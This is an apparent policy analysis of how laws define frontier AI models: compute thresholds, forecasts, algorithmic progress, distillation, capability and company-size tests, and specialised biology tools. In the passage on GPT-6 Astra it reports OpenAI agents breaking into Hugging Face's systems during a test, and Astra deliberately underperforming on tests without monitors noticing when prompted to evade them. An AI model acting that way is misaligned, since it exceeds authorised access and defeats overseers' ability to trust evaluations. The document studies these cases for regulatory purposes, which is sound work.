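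The EU and California both count fine-tuning as well as the main training run. The EU also counts the generation of synthetic training data, and California also counts reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for good results. In 2024, Heim and Koessler advised against this broader count. Fine-tuning then usually added about 1% to a model's compute, and at most about 14% in the large models they knew of, so they saw little point in remeasuring compute after every change. Developers have since shifted much more effort into training after the main run, and the broader count now looks like the better choice.

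### How many models will cross the lines?

A training-compute threshold that covered a handful of models in 2023 will cover many more as computing gets cheaper and companies spend more on it. To forecast how many, Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, started with the total computing power devoted to AI, which they expected to grow by a factor of about 4.1 each year. They assumed that 40% of it would go to training publicly released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028.

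They then divided this compute among models of different sizes, following the pattern of 2017 to 2023. Most training compute goes to the largest models. In 2023, models within a factor of ten of the largest accounted for 90% of it, or 1.22 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If those models averaged 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP each, for example, there would have been about six. They produced the forecasts by repeating this kind of calculation for each size and year, with a range of assumptions about growth and the largest run.

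| Threshold | Median forecast | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Above 10²⁵ FLOP | 165 models in total by the end of 2028 | 103–306 |
| Above 10²⁶ FLOP | 81 models in total by the end of 2028 | 45–148 |
| Within a factor of ten of the largest run so far | 14–16 new models a year | 6–35 |

At the time of the forecast, about 30 public models exceeded the EU's threshold and two exceeded the US threshold. The forecast does not show how many models regulators will have to supervise, because some models will be available only in China, for example. Its database also includes only notable models, so it probably misses many of the smaller ones.

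Epoch AI, a nonprofit institute that tracks AI development, reached similar results with a related method. Its *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. The uncertainty is large, with 10 such models by 2027 in the conservative scenario and 80 in the aggressive one.

These forecasts are hard to check because the leading companies rarely disclose their training compute. Epoch AI lists 33 models that it believes exceed 10²⁵ FLOP and another 22 that might. But the newest entries date from mid-2025, so the list provides little evidence about growth since the forecasts. Only two models on the list, Grok 3 and Claude Opus 4, have estimates above 10²⁶ FLOP, and Epoch AI calls the estimate for Claude Opus 4 speculative.

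The number of models above the American threshold appears to have grown more slowly than forecasts assumed. Training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI. Yet the largest run in its 2026 summary is Grok 4, at roughly 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, barely above its estimate of 4.6 × 10²⁶ for Grok 3. Larger secret runs may explain part of this gap, but some developers also chose smaller runs. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* records that OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5 because it concentrated on the later stages of training a smaller model.

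That choice also shows how a sensible threshold can fail. In 2024, Transformer suggested, as an example, a threshold above GPT-4's compute and below what people expected GPT-5 to use. GPT-5 might have fallen below that threshold, depending on how high it was set.

The public and rival companies cannot tell whether GPT-4.5 is above or below California's compute threshold. Epoch AI's estimate of 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP would put both GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 below it. But Epoch AI inferred that figure from benchmark scores, a method that is off by a factor of 2.2 on average. An error of that size could raise the estimate to 1.4 × 10²⁶, which is above the threshold. OpenAI knows the answer, and the law requires only the developer to know it.

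### A line that moves with the largest run

Kumar and Manning's third threshold would cover only models within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far. A regulator could then plan for a steady workload of about 15 new models a year, instead of a number that grows faster each year.

With Grok 4 as the largest run, this moving line would be at about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Llama 3.1 405B would be exempt, and GPT-4.5 would be covered if Epoch AI's estimate is right. If one company then trained a model with 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP, the line would jump to 6 × 10²⁶, and Grok 4 and every other model with an estimate on Epoch AI's list would fall below it. A definition by rank has the same weakness. A legislature could avoid this by keeping existing models covered and applying the new line only to later ones.

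Developers would lose some predictability too. A company deciding whether to start a training run would need to know how much compute its competitors had used, which they have good reasons to keep secret. A regulator could collect the figures confidentially and announce a threshold once a year. The EU could approximate this by issuing regular delegated acts.

A compute threshold may need to rise or fall over time, depending on the law's purpose. Heim and Koessler favour raising it if experience shows that the models above it pose limited risks, or if too many small developers start to cross it. They also say that better algorithms could justify lowering it, because developers can then build equally capable models with less compute. A rising threshold suits a law meant to identify new dangers when they first appear in the largest models. A law meant to track a particular danger, such as the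 ability to write working cyberattacks, would have to lower its threshold as developers needed less compute to build that ability.

### Better algorithms

The compute needed to reach a given capability falls because researchers find better training methods and, above all, better data. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) studied more than 200 language model evaluations and found that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, which is a factor of 2.8 a year.

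More recent estimates of algorithmic progress tend to be higher. In February 2026, Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gave a best guess of about tenfold a year, including the later stages of training, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* based its estimate on the models that reached each level of a benchmark index with the least training compute.

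If a capability first required C₀ operations and the requirement falls by a factor of r each year, it drops below a threshold T after

t = log(C₀ / T) / log(r) years.

The estimated times below are for a capability that first appeared in a model trained with 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about as much compute as Grok 4 used.

| Yearly fall in required compute | Below 10²⁶ FLOP after | Below 10²⁵ FLOP after |
|---|---|---|
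| 2× (Epoch AI, low end) | 28 months | 68 months |
| 2.8× (Ho and colleagues) | 19 months | 45 months |
| 10× (Epoch AI, best guess) | 8 months | 20 months |
| 50× (Epoch AI, high end) | 5 months | 12 months |
| 60× (MIRI) | 5 months | 11 months |

Based on Epoch AI's best guess, a dangerous ability that first appears in a model covered by California's law could be available in an exempt model eight months later. It would take another year for a model with that ability to escape the EU's presumption of systemic risk. The EU's lower threshold keeps such models covered for longer, but it also covers many more models that turn out to be harmless.

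These figures are rough. Epoch AI's essay says the evidence "looks pretty shoddy", partly because companies disclose little about their training runs. Many estimates also rely on benchmarks, which developers can target without making a model more useful in practice. In one simple, direct comparison, gpt-oss-20b used about the same training compute as GPT-3 but does much better on a broad test of academic knowledge, which implies a gain of only two to five times a year.

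Some algorithmic improvements help large training runs more than small ones. In one set of experiments that Epoch AI describes, switching from an older network design to a modern transformer cut the compute needed by a factor of 6.3 at 10¹⁵ FLOP and by a factor of 26 at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. If most progress were of this kind, small developers would benefit less and the threshold would remain effective for longer.

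Better data, by contrast, can help a small developer immediately. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained combinations of model designs and public datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, newer data made training 12 times more efficient, and newer designs made it 3.7 times more efficient. If the two gains multiply, the total is about 44-fold over six years, or slightly less than a doubling each year. This is far below the other recent estimates, but the experiment used very small models and public recipes, and it left out the later stages of training. Still, it suggests that a regulator who tracks only chips would miss much of what makes models improve.

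In *Data-Centric AI Governance*, Gupta, Walker and colleagues (2024) argue against compute thresholds by showing that UniLSeg, a model with 170 million parameters, outlines objects in images more accurately than PaliGemma, which has 3 billion. This is good evidence that small models can excel at narrow tasks, but weaker evidence against a threshold meant to identify general-purpose models that can do many things well.

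### Distillation and reuse

Distillation is a more direct way to get capability with less training compute. A developer trains a small "student" model on the outputs of a large "teacher". Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, which kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the training compute. If the same ratio held for a teacher trained on 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the student would need only 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so it would fall below both the American and European thresholds with nearly all of the teacher's capabilities.

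The EU partly addresses this problem. When developers work out whether a distilled or compressed model is general-purpose, they must count the compute that went into the original, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). If the same rule applied to the systemic-risk threshold, the student model in this example would stay well above the line. New York's original text would also have covered such models, but the legislature removed that part.

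Counting the teacher model's compute is easiest when one company makes both the teacher and the student. A competitor that trains a student on answers bought from another company's service may not know how much compute the teacher required. The regulator might know, but it would still have to find out where the competitor's training data came from.

Distillation is only one shortcut. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, summarises work by Pistillo and Villalobos on four ways to build a highly capable model below a training threshold:

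- fine-tuning a smaller model that someone has already trained
- reusing components of existing models
- expanding an existing model into a larger one, so that training does not start from nothing
- giving a model far more computation than usual when it answers.

The EU's one-third rule can miss large improvements made to a model after its main training run. A company that fine-tuned Llama 3.1 405B would have to use about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP before the guidelines treated it as the provider of a new model. But Heim and Koessler cite research in which improvements after the main training run matched the gain from a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute, and much of that improvement can come from comparatively little compute. The rule therefore measures the compute used to change a model rather than the growth in its abilities, which is what matters for safety.

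SB 1047 would have used a fixed amount of compute instead. Fine-tuning a covered model with more than 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP would have created a new covered model with its own duties, while a smaller modification would have produced only a "derivative". This rule is simpler because a modifier doesn't need to know how much compute the original model used, but it has the same weakness.

### Computation spent on reasoning

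For years, developers improved models mainly by enlarging pretraining, the initial training run. Since late 2024, they have also used reinforcement learning to train models to work through a problem at length before answering. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss, a measure of error in predicting text, but capability scores of 127 and 149, respectively. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning.

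Caputo saw this shift as a threat to the whole legal framework. In early 2025, several companies were reportedly disappointed with their latest large pretraining runs, and some researchers expected the supply of good text to run out. If scale was no longer the main source of progress, Caputo argued, more companies could reach the frontier by different routes, and regulators could no longer find them by watching a few enormous training runs.

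Pretraining has not stalled. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for the evaluation organisation METR, found that the loss of OpenAI's models had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. But OpenAI published loss by release date, not by compute, so the trend does not show how much of the improvement came from larger runs. Size alone also does not guarantee a better model. Grok 4's developer pretrained it on more data than any earlier model, yet testers did not find it markedly better than smaller rivals such as GPT-5, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*.

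In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss. Kaplan (2026) replied for Anthropic in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning. Limiting it could push developers to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has safety problems of its own. A compute threshold that counted only pretraining would create the same incentive. The EU and California avoid this by counting compute from both stages, but they count every operation equally, even if one stage adds much more capability per operation than the other.

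Computation at the moment of answering is harder to deal with, because it does not enter the total at all. At two operations per parameter for each token, an answer of 10,000 tokens from Llama 3.1 405B costs about

2 × (405 × 10⁹) × 10,000 ≈ 8 × 10¹⁵ FLOP.

A user could have the model attempt a hard problem a thousand times and keep the best answer. This would take about 8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, or seven hours on a single A100 at full speed. The user might get a solution that the model would almost never find in one attempt, but the model's training compute would still be 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Ansari suggests that a capability requiring 10²⁶ FLOP of training in a model that answers directly might require only 10²⁴ in one that relies heavily on repeated attempts and long reasoning.

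Repeated attempts are of limited help to an attacker, who has to pay for them again with every problem. They also work best when a correct answer is easy to recognise, but this is often true of cyberattacks, where the attacker can see whether the program breaks in.

### What the law could do instead

As Ansari summarises it, Hooker's critique is that the relationship between training compute and risk is unstable, that more compute doesn't always mean more risk, and that thresholds don't account for what people can get out of a model after training. Heim and Koessler accept some of these challenges but think the critique lacks nuance, particularly about what a threshold should do. A threshold that sometimes flags low-risk models is still useful, provided that crossing it doesn't automatically trigger drastic restrictions.

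This reply is convincing for harmless models above the threshold. Their developers can run the tests, show that the models are harmless and avoid further measures, at least under the EU's rules. The reply is less convincing for dangerous models below the threshold. A filter has to catch most dangerous models, but a fixed threshold will catch a smaller share each year as models trained with less compute gain today's frontier abilities. The EU can designate such a model or lower the threshold, while the states would have to amend their laws.

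Some flaws in compute thresholds could be fixed just by counting compute more fully. Legislators could require developers to include the compute behind any model they distilled, expanded or reused, and the EU already does some of this. Transformer suggested counting reinforcement learning, which the law now does, and perhaps also the compute used to generate answers. Counting compute used for answers is awkward because the total depends on what customers do after release and can grow without any change to the model. A regulator could instead ask the developer to test the model with ample compute, so that the results reflect what a determined user could achieve.

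Another option is to cover any model that performs as well as one above the threshold, as an early version of SB 1047 did. This would cover newer models that reach the same performance with less compute, but developers could no longer be sure before training whether the law applied. Transformer called the clause "a bit of a fudge" but said it might be necessary. Pistillo and colleagues also accept that thresholds need to be supported by capability tests and monitoring after release.

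Ansari would also place controls where models run, for instance by having cloud companies identify customers and keep records of use. The technology for 15 of the 20 measures Ansari examined is already in commercial use. But none was adequate against a well-resourced state running its own models, and the measures that depend on a cloud provider don't work when someone runs an open-weight model on private hardware. Monitoring individual requests would also intrude on users' privacy far more than recording the size of a training run.

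## Would measured capability or company size draw a better line?

Training compute is only an indirect guide to a model's danger, so legislators could instead base the rules on direct tests of its abilities or on the size of the company that builds it.

### Compute, capability and risk

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, argue that different thresholds suit different purposes. As in Heim and Koessler's proposal, compute would serve only as a first filter. A capability threshold is a level of ability at which the developer must add safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), for example, has one threshold for models that could significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make a known biological weapon, and another for models that could replace the few hundred specialists able to develop a new weapon of this kind.

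A risk threshold is a limit on the probability and severity of the harm itself. Such limits are common in other industries. American aviation rules allow a failure that would prevent a safe landing no more than once in a billion flight hours. In Britain, a nuclear plant is unacceptable if it exposes a member of the public to a yearly risk of death above 1 in 10,000, and broadly acceptable if that risk is below 1 in a million.

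Koessler and her co-authors consider risk thresholds the best kind of threshold in theory. A government could apply the same risk limit to cyberattacks and biological weapons, and a company that set its limit in advance could not decide afterwards that whatever risk it found was acceptable. But nobody has the numbers needed to calculate the risk.

Suppose a government will tolerate at most one additional biological attack in 1,000 years as a result of a model's release. Testers find that the model raises a terrorist group's chance of success from 0.01% to 0.05%. If five groups try each year, the model adds

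5 × (0.05% − 0.01%) = 0.2%

a year, or one attack in 500 years, which is too many. If only one group tries each year, the model adds one attack in 2,500 years, which is within the limit. The testers measured the same ability in both cases. The answer depends on the number of groups, and no test of the model can reveal that.

Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) write in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* that, for rare catastrophes, such estimates may suggest a very broad range and no clear line. They recommend thresholds with a margin of safety. Koessler and colleagues add that a company that must meet a risk limit has an incentive to produce low estimates.

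They therefore want companies to base decisions mainly on capability and to use risk estimates when setting the capability thresholds. A company would decide how much risk is tolerable, map the ways a model could lead to harm, and work out the capability level at which the risk would become too high. In 2024 they found that companies mostly asked whether a capability *could* cause a disaster and ignored how likely this was, which can make thresholds too strict. They also think that regulators, not companies, are the most legitimate people to decide how much risk is acceptable.

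### A capability threshold in practice

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two thresholds for dangerous abilities. A model is "High" if it could amplify existing ways of causing severe harm and "Critical" if it could create unprecedented ones, according to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. High models need safeguards before release, and Critical models also need them during development, even if the company never plans to release the model.

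In September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its first model to reach the Critical threshold, in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes most of the process.

OpenAI prepared for criminals using the model to attack well-protected systems, and for the model attacking such systems without authorisation. The second threat was plausible because other OpenAI agents had recently broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while taking a cybersecurity test.

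A model is Critical if it can, without human help, find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems. It is also Critical if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets given only a broad goal.

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the training data had contained some of the answers, so it built a new test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra did far better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws. Experts then had it attack a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. It found new flaws in both and combined them into complete attacks. In one, opening a web page file in the browser let the attacker run commands on the computer.

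On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical capabilities. It confirmed the finding on 1 September.

OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and began monitoring all of the model's work as an agent. This monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The company also delayed a large training run until 28 August, partly because of the Hugging Face incident. It trained Astra to refuse more requests for help with attacks, and the model resisted 91.5% of jailbreak attempts in one set of tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. At first, only a small group of testers could use Astra's most advanced cybersecurity abilities.

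A capability threshold can therefore change what a company does, at considerable cost. It can also match the safeguards to the danger, which a compute threshold cannot do. But OpenAI wrote the threshold, ran the tests and decided that its own safeguards were good enough. It released Astra two days after announcing that the model was Critical.

GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes policies of this kind as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. California uses compute and revenue to decide which companies must publish a safety framework, but each company chooses the capability thresholds in it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with the California and EU laws, sorts dangerous abilities into three tiers. Its top tier for cyberattack has almost the same definition as the Critical threshold in the company's Preparedness Framework.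 The Frontier Governance Framework applies only to models that the two laws cover. The Preparedness Framework does not depend on legal compute thresholds, so it could apply to a dangerous model that used too little compute to fall under California's law.

But a company can change its own policy. Anthropic originally promised to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. In February 2026 it stopped making commitments of this kind that would hold whatever its competitors did. It now separates its own plans from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development. This concern is reasonable, but it also supports putting the thresholds in law, where they would bind every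 developer at once.

### Why capability is hard to measure

A regulator cannot test a model before it exists. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* points out that capability definitions therefore work poorly for rules on development, although they can work for rules on release. Developers can test unfinished versions, and OpenAI reached its conclusion about Astra while some training was still under way. But by then the model could already attack well-defended systems, and someone could have stolen it. A rule based on a compute threshold, by contrast, can require good security from the first day of training.

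A poor test result is also hard to interpret, because the model may lack the ability or the testers may have given it bad tools or too little time. OpenAI treats the results of any one round of testing as a lower bound on what people may achieve with the model later.

Good results can be ambiguous too. Anthropic (2026) found its capability levels "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". In biology, its models now pass most of the tests that the company can run quickly, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. But a model that answers questions about viruses correctly might still not help a terrorist much in a laboratory, so the results don't show that the risk is high either. Anthropic supported an extensive laboratory trial to find out, but the results were still ambiguous. Such studies also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

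Both companies have responded by adding safeguards when they cannot rule out that a model has crossed a threshold. That is sensible for a company but hard to write into law. A law that applied whenever a developer couldn't rule out danger would cover more and more models as they passed the easy tests, while one that required proof of danger would often apply too late.

Models may also recognise tests and perform badly on purpose. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra could do so without the company's monitors noticing. OpenAI had pushed the model to evade the monitors, so this does not show that Astra would hide its abilities unprompted. The company also found Astra better than GPT-5.6 Sol at respecting safety restrictions. Still, if a model can deliberately score low, a low score is weak evidence that it lacks a capability.

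Capability tests also become less useful as models reach the maximum score. Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench cannot distinguish it from a model twice as good. A legislature that had written that test into a statute would now need to replace the test. Bommasani and colleagues recommend that governments be able to change both the metric behind a threshold and its value.

The most serious problem with a law based on measured capability is that it could discourage developers from testing for dangerous abilities. If frontier rules applied only to developers whose models had shown such abilities, a developer could avoid the rules by not looking for them, as Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) point out in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*. This would be especially damaging because the public depends on developers for much of what it knows about these dangers.

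This objection applies to using capability to decide who the law covers. It is much weaker if some other threshold already requires the developer to run the tests, and the results decide only which safeguards the model needs. The developer could then no longer avoid regulation by not testing, though it might still test halfheartedly.

### How far behind the best model?

Another option is to compare models with one another. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) treats a general-purpose model or system as frontier if it is "no more than a year behind" the best across a wide range of general benchmarks. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, similarly counts a general-purpose model as frontier if it outperforms every model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months.

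A definition based on measured capability keeps up with better algorithms automatically. It would cover a small company that matched last year's best model with a tenth of the compute, or by distilling a competitor's model. Developers can also look up how released models score, whereas their competitors' training compute is usually secret. But a developer cannot be sure before training how well its own model will perform.

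The number of models that qualify also depends on how fast the field is moving. Suppose the best model in wide use a year ago scored 150 on some general index, and today's best scores 164. A new model that scores 160, four points behind the leader, beats last year's best and counts as frontier. If progress had been slower and today's best scored only 152, a new model four points behind it would score 148 and would not count.

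Brundage and colleagues acknowledge this problem, and also that a system trained on specialised data could be dangerous while doing badly on general benchmarks. They chose the definition for research and policy discussion, and write that easier proxies, such as compute, revenue or spending, can be more predictable for companies subject to regulation. If a legislature adopted a relative definition, they would want someone to have the power to change it.

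Like any definition by rank, this one also drops models once others overtake them. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* discusses basing the definition instead on how well regulators understand a model, which would avoid this problem. American chemicals law works similarly. The Environmental Protection Agency lists substances that companies have manufactured in the country, and any substance not on the list counts as new and faces extra controls. An AI model would likewise leave the frontier category once regulators were familiar with its abilities and risks. This fits the purpose of frontier regulation well, since much of the worry is about undiscovered abilities. But someone would have to decide when a model was familiar enough, and the evidence would come from the same imperfect tests.

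### Regulating the company

One of Anthropic's capability thresholds is hardly about an individual model at all. It concerns AI that automates AI research, and one way to meet it is for the pace of AI progress to double, plausibly because of automation. In Anthropic's own example, a normal year brings three times as much compute and algorithms that are three times as efficient, a ninefold gain overall. At double the pace, a single year would bring two years' worth of progress, or

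9 × 9 = 81 times.

Nobody could measure this with a benchmark. An inspector would need the company's research records.

Ball and the Yale law professor Ramakrishnan would make the company the main object of frontier regulation because, they argue, many dangers do not come from a model's properties. An employee might sabotage the systems that keep a developer's models safe, or a foreign government might steal a training method and build a powerful model. Two models can also be more dangerous together than apart. If a highly capable agent lacked information on making biological weapons and a much weaker model had it, a regulator who tested each separately might miss what they could do in combination. For similar reasons, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine whole companies.

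Rules on models also have to define what counts as a *new* model. Developers constantly fine-tune their models, combine them and connect them to tools. Requiring a full safety report after every small change would be absurd, but a looser rule could miss an important change. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest an approach that doesn't need this definition, in which a large developer would report at regular intervals on any major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies it has found in any of its systems. It would also report between those dates if it made a decision likely to increase capabilities substantially or create a serious risk.

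Ball and Ramakrishnan use financial supervision as their example. In the United States, the rules for a bank often depend on characteristics of the bank, such as its size, while the rules for medicines apply to each drug. Drug development is slow, and a pill that has left the factory does not usually become more dangerous because of something the manufacturer does later. But a failure inside a bank can make a safe financial product risky overnight. They think frontier AI is more like banking, because a widely used system constantly faces new jailbreaks and other attacks, and its safety depends on the developer's continuing efforts to protect it.

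The comparison works well for models that run on a developer's own servers. It works less well for open-weight models, which are more like the pill in that the developer cannot update or monitor the copies other people have downloaded.

Ball and Ramakrishnan draft an illustrative rule for any company that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. In 2025, they estimated that five to ten American companies were at the frontier. A legislature could choose a different amount or count only spending on compute. It could also combine company-based and model-based rules, so that a company that trained one model above 10²⁶ FLOP would have duties covering all its risky activities.

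A company might try to avoid regulation by dividing its spending among several subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators have long experience with such tricks. In banking, for instance, regulators look at who controls a group of companies. An attempt to disguise a frontier developer would probably be obvious, because so few companies can build frontier models.

### Revenue and training cost

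The American state laws combine a compute threshold with a test of company size. Under SB 53, a company that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations is a frontier developer. It is a *large* frontier developer if it and its affiliates also had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Only large frontier developers have to publish a safety framework, while the others have lighter duties. New York and Illinois use the same $500 million figure.

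Revenue is easy to check because companies already calculate it, and counting affiliates makes it harder to avoid the law by splitting up a business. The test also spares universities and small companies the heaviest paperwork. But a developer can build a dangerous model before it sells anything, and a start-up with $2 billion from investors can have no revenue. The test also applies late, because a developer whose revenue first passes $500 million in March 2027 does not become a large frontier developer until January 2028.

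New York's original minimum of $100 million in compute costs avoided both problems, because a well-funded start-up could reach it without any customers. In March 2026, New York switched to the revenue test, which made its law more consistent with California's but measures a developer's commercial success rather than its spending on training.

A cost test has a weakness of its own, because computing gets cheaper. California's vetoed SB 1047 combined a $100 million minimum with the 10²⁶ threshold. The two correspond to the same training run when computing costs

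$100 million ÷ 10²⁶ = $1 per 10¹⁸ operations.

In 2024 the price was higher than that, so the cost test did not exempt any model above the compute threshold, according to *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*. If the price fell to 25 cents, a run of 10²⁶ operations would cost $25 million, and a model would need more than 4 × 10²⁶ operations to meet both conditions. In effect, the compute threshold would rise as chips improved. This would protect small developers from a law designed for large ones. But exempt models would also become more capable, both because they could use more operations and because better algorithms make each operation more productive.

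### Small developers with dangerous models

Any test of company size can miss a small or new company with a dangerous model. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that their approach may be inadequate if dangerous abilities spread to models well behind the frontier. They argue that it would still be necessary, because the largest developers would continue to create new kinds of risk that governments would need to understand. If only a few smaller companies had dangerous models, a government could write separate rules for them. If many did, it might have to restrict who can possess or use powerful models, which would threaten personal liberty and might not work without international cooperation. Ball and Ramakrishnan would invest heavily in protecting critical infrastructure, but they admit that they "do not have any very good answer" on how to regulate the remaining risks.

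This is a fair reply if large companies always reach new dangers first. A new company founded by experienced researchers might get there at almost the same time, however, and here the choice of size test matters a great deal. Four imaginary developers show how:

- An **established lab** has the best model on the market, trained with 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The model can write working cyberattacks, and the company's revenue is $20 billion.
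- A **start-up** has used better algorithms to build a model only six months behind the best, with 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. It can also write working cyberattacks. The company spent $1.2 billion on research last year and has no revenue.
- A **retailer** with $50 billion in revenue has trained a general-purpose model with 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The model is two years behind the best and has no dangerous abilities.
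- A **biology company** with $5 million in revenue has trained a model on genetic sequences with 10²⁴ FLOP. It can help design dangerous viruses but cannot do much else.

| Developer | More than 10²⁶ FLOP | Dangerous capability | Within a year of the best | Revenue above $500 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Established lab | Caught | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| Start-up | **Missed** | Caught | Caught | **Missed** |
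| Retailer | Caught, though harmless | Exempt | Exempt | Caught, though harmless |
| Biology company | **Missed** | Caught | **Missed** | **Missed** |

The strictest duties in the state laws require both high compute and high revenue, so they would apply to the established lab and the retailer but not to the start-up. Covering the retailer is a fairly minor mistake, since a company of that size can afford to test its model and write a safety framework. Exempting the start-up is worse. Ball and Ramakrishnan's $1 billion spending test would cover the start-up. New York's original law would not have, because it also required 10²⁶ operations, at least for models not distilled from larger ones.

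The capability test gets every case right, but only because, in the example, somebody has already measured capabilities accurately. If no law required the start-up to look for cyber abilities, it might never find them, or might prefer not to know about them.

A better law could therefore require testing from any developer that exceeds either a compute threshold or a spending threshold, and base the required safeguards on the results. The EU already lets a developer above its compute threshold use evidence about capabilities to argue for an exemption. Under the combined rule, the established lab, the start-up and the retailer would all have to test their models, but the retailer would not have to do anything more. The rule would cover some harmless models and would be only as reliable as the tests, but a company could no longer avoid scrutiny just by training efficiently or having no customers.

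It would still not cover the biology company. President Biden's executive order would have, because it set a separate threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. The three state laws have no equivalent threshold.

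## Which dangerous AI systems fall outside the frontier category?

Frontier laws rest on the idea that the most dangerous models are also the most general and the most expensive to train. Some specialised chemistry and biology tools are exceptions. The idea holds better for general models, but only for a few months at a time, because developers soon publish open-weight models with similar abilities.

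### Specialised tools

A drug-discovery model proposes molecules that might work as medicines and normally avoids toxic ones. One research group set such a model to seek toxic molecules instead. It proposed tens of thousands in less than six hours of computing, according to *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review of methods for designing cancer drugs. Anderljung and colleagues put the number at more than 40,000. The molecules included known chemical weapons and new compounds predicted to be even more toxic.

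The experiment showed that turning a medical tool to a harmful purpose takes very little work. Nobody made or tested the new molecules, so it did not show that they were as toxic as predicted. The list included known weapons, which suggests that the search was finding toxic molecules, but a chemist could have looked those weapons up. An attacker would also need the ingredients, a way to make the substance, and the skill to handle it safely.

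Anderljung and colleagues cite this case but leave narrow models out of their definition of frontier AI. They worry mainly about abilities that nobody intended or foresaw. Someone who builds a model to find toxic compounds or more virulent pathogens can foresee the harm, so they think "more targeted regulation" may fit better. They believe existing laws should already cover the deliberate creation of dangerous narrow models, and that closing any gaps would be urgent. Their definition still includes general models that someone could fine-tune to be severely dangerous in one field.

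This division makes sense for tools that are dangerous by design. It is less convincing for the drug-discovery model, whose developers wanted to find medicines. The harmful intent came later, from a different user, and frontier developers face the same problem with misuse.

It is hard to judge how much danger these tools add. Gupta and colleagues point out that chemists have used computers since the 1980s to discover drugs, including ritonavir, a medicine for HIV and COVID-19. They want governments to ask how much risk AI adds beyond older methods. They also warn that small models can match large ones in "niche, and potentially risky, areas", so their paper supports both caution about regulating these tools and doubt about using size to decide which models to regulate.

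An attacker without much training may get more help from a general model than from a specialised one. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that general models now outperform PhD-level experts at writing laboratory protocols and troubleshooting experiments. A specialised tool could propose a design, and a general model could help a novice with the practical work. Safeguards on the general model would then help against the novice, but a trained chemist could do that work without the model.

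### A lower threshold for biology

President Biden's executive order tried to cover specialised biological models with a threshold of 10²³ training operations, a thousand times lower than its general threshold. The lower figure makes sense because a biological model is trained on one subject, while a language model trained with the same number of operations has to learn grammar, history, programming and everything else.

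Evo 2, a model of DNA that the Arc Institute released in 2025, shows the difference. It has 40 billion parameters and learned from 9.3 trillion letters of DNA, so the standard formula gives

6 × (40 × 10⁹) × (9.3 × 10¹²) ≈ 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

Evo 2's training used 22 times as much computation as the executive order's biological threshold, but about one forty-fifth of California's threshold. Its developers left viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants out of the training data. But because the model's parameters are public, someone with the missing data could train it further.

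A lower compute threshold also has gaps. The order's biological threshold applied only to models trained mainly on biological sequences, so a developer could have avoided it by mixing in enough ordinary text. And training a small model for designing molecules could take far fewer than 10²³ operations.

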